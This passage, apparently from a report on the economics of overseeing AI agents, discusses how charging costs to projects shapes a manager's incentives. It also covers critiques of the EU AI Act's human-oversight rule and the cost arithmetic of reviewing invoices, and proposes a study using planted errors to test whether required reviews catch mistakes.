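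Eulerich and colleagues also recommend a central unit, partly because firms miscalculate what it takes to run, maintain and troubleshoot robots. They advise firms to keep assessing whether each automation is better than doing the work by hand. That comparison is reliable only if the firm counts all the work the automation creates, including handling exceptions.

Charging for that work is not enough by itself. Take the earlier manager who earns 10% of recorded savings and is thinking of dropping the review of flagged invoices. The effect on the manager's pay depends on what the firm charges to the project:

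| Costs charged to the project | Change in manager's monthly pay from dropping the review |
| --- | --- |
| Neither reviews nor error losses | $0 |
| Reviews only | +$150 |
| Reviews and error losses | −$410 |

If the firm charges the project for reviews but not for errors, the manager has a financial incentive to cut reviews. Charging the project for exception handling similarly encourages the manager to reduce the number of exceptions. The manager can do this by fixing the faulty data that causes many of them or, more quickly, by changing the settings so that the agent flags fewer cases. To find out which the manager did, someone outside the project, such as an internal auditor, could check a random sample of the cases that the agent did not flag. The manager should not control the budget for that check.

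### Whether required checks catch errors

The best evidence that these pressures change behaviour is that workplace injuries fell after US states protected workers who claimed compensation. Pressure from clients may explain why KAS Bank kept people checking its robots' reports, though one bank is weak evidence. No known study has measured whether liability, insurance or internal controls lead firms to spend more on overseeing AI agents.

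*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on compulsory human oversight without evidence that it reduces risk. Michigan's experience partly supports the objection, since almost half of the fraud findings were probably wrong even when staff were involved.

A badly chosen rule can waste money. If a law made the firm in the invoice example review all 10,000 invoices a month, the reviews would cost $15,000. When each error costs $50, even perfect reviewers would prevent only $10,000 of losses. The firm would do better to review only the flagged invoices.

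The conclusion changes when errors do more damage. If each error costs $500, counting losses to everyone affected, full review is better than none even if reviewers catch only a little over 15% of errors. Compulsory review of dismissals or benefit decisions could therefore be worthwhile even with fairly inattentive reviewers, although spending the same money on longer reviews of fewer cases might achieve more.

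Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents because firms intend agents to work largely without people. A rule requiring a person at every step would remove much of the reason for buying an agent. A regulator could instead set a limit on the errors that get through and let each firm decide how to meet it, but the regulator would then need to measure those errors independently.

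The delay to the EU's rules lets researchers measure the rules' effect. Before December 2027, they could record how long people at some European firms spend reviewing each decision by recruitment agents, which the rules will cover, and by invoice agents, which the rules won't cover. They could also plant errors in both kinds of work. If review times later rose more for recruitment than for invoices, the rules would probably be the reason. If reviewers spent longer but caught no more of the planted errors, the critics would have a much stronger case.
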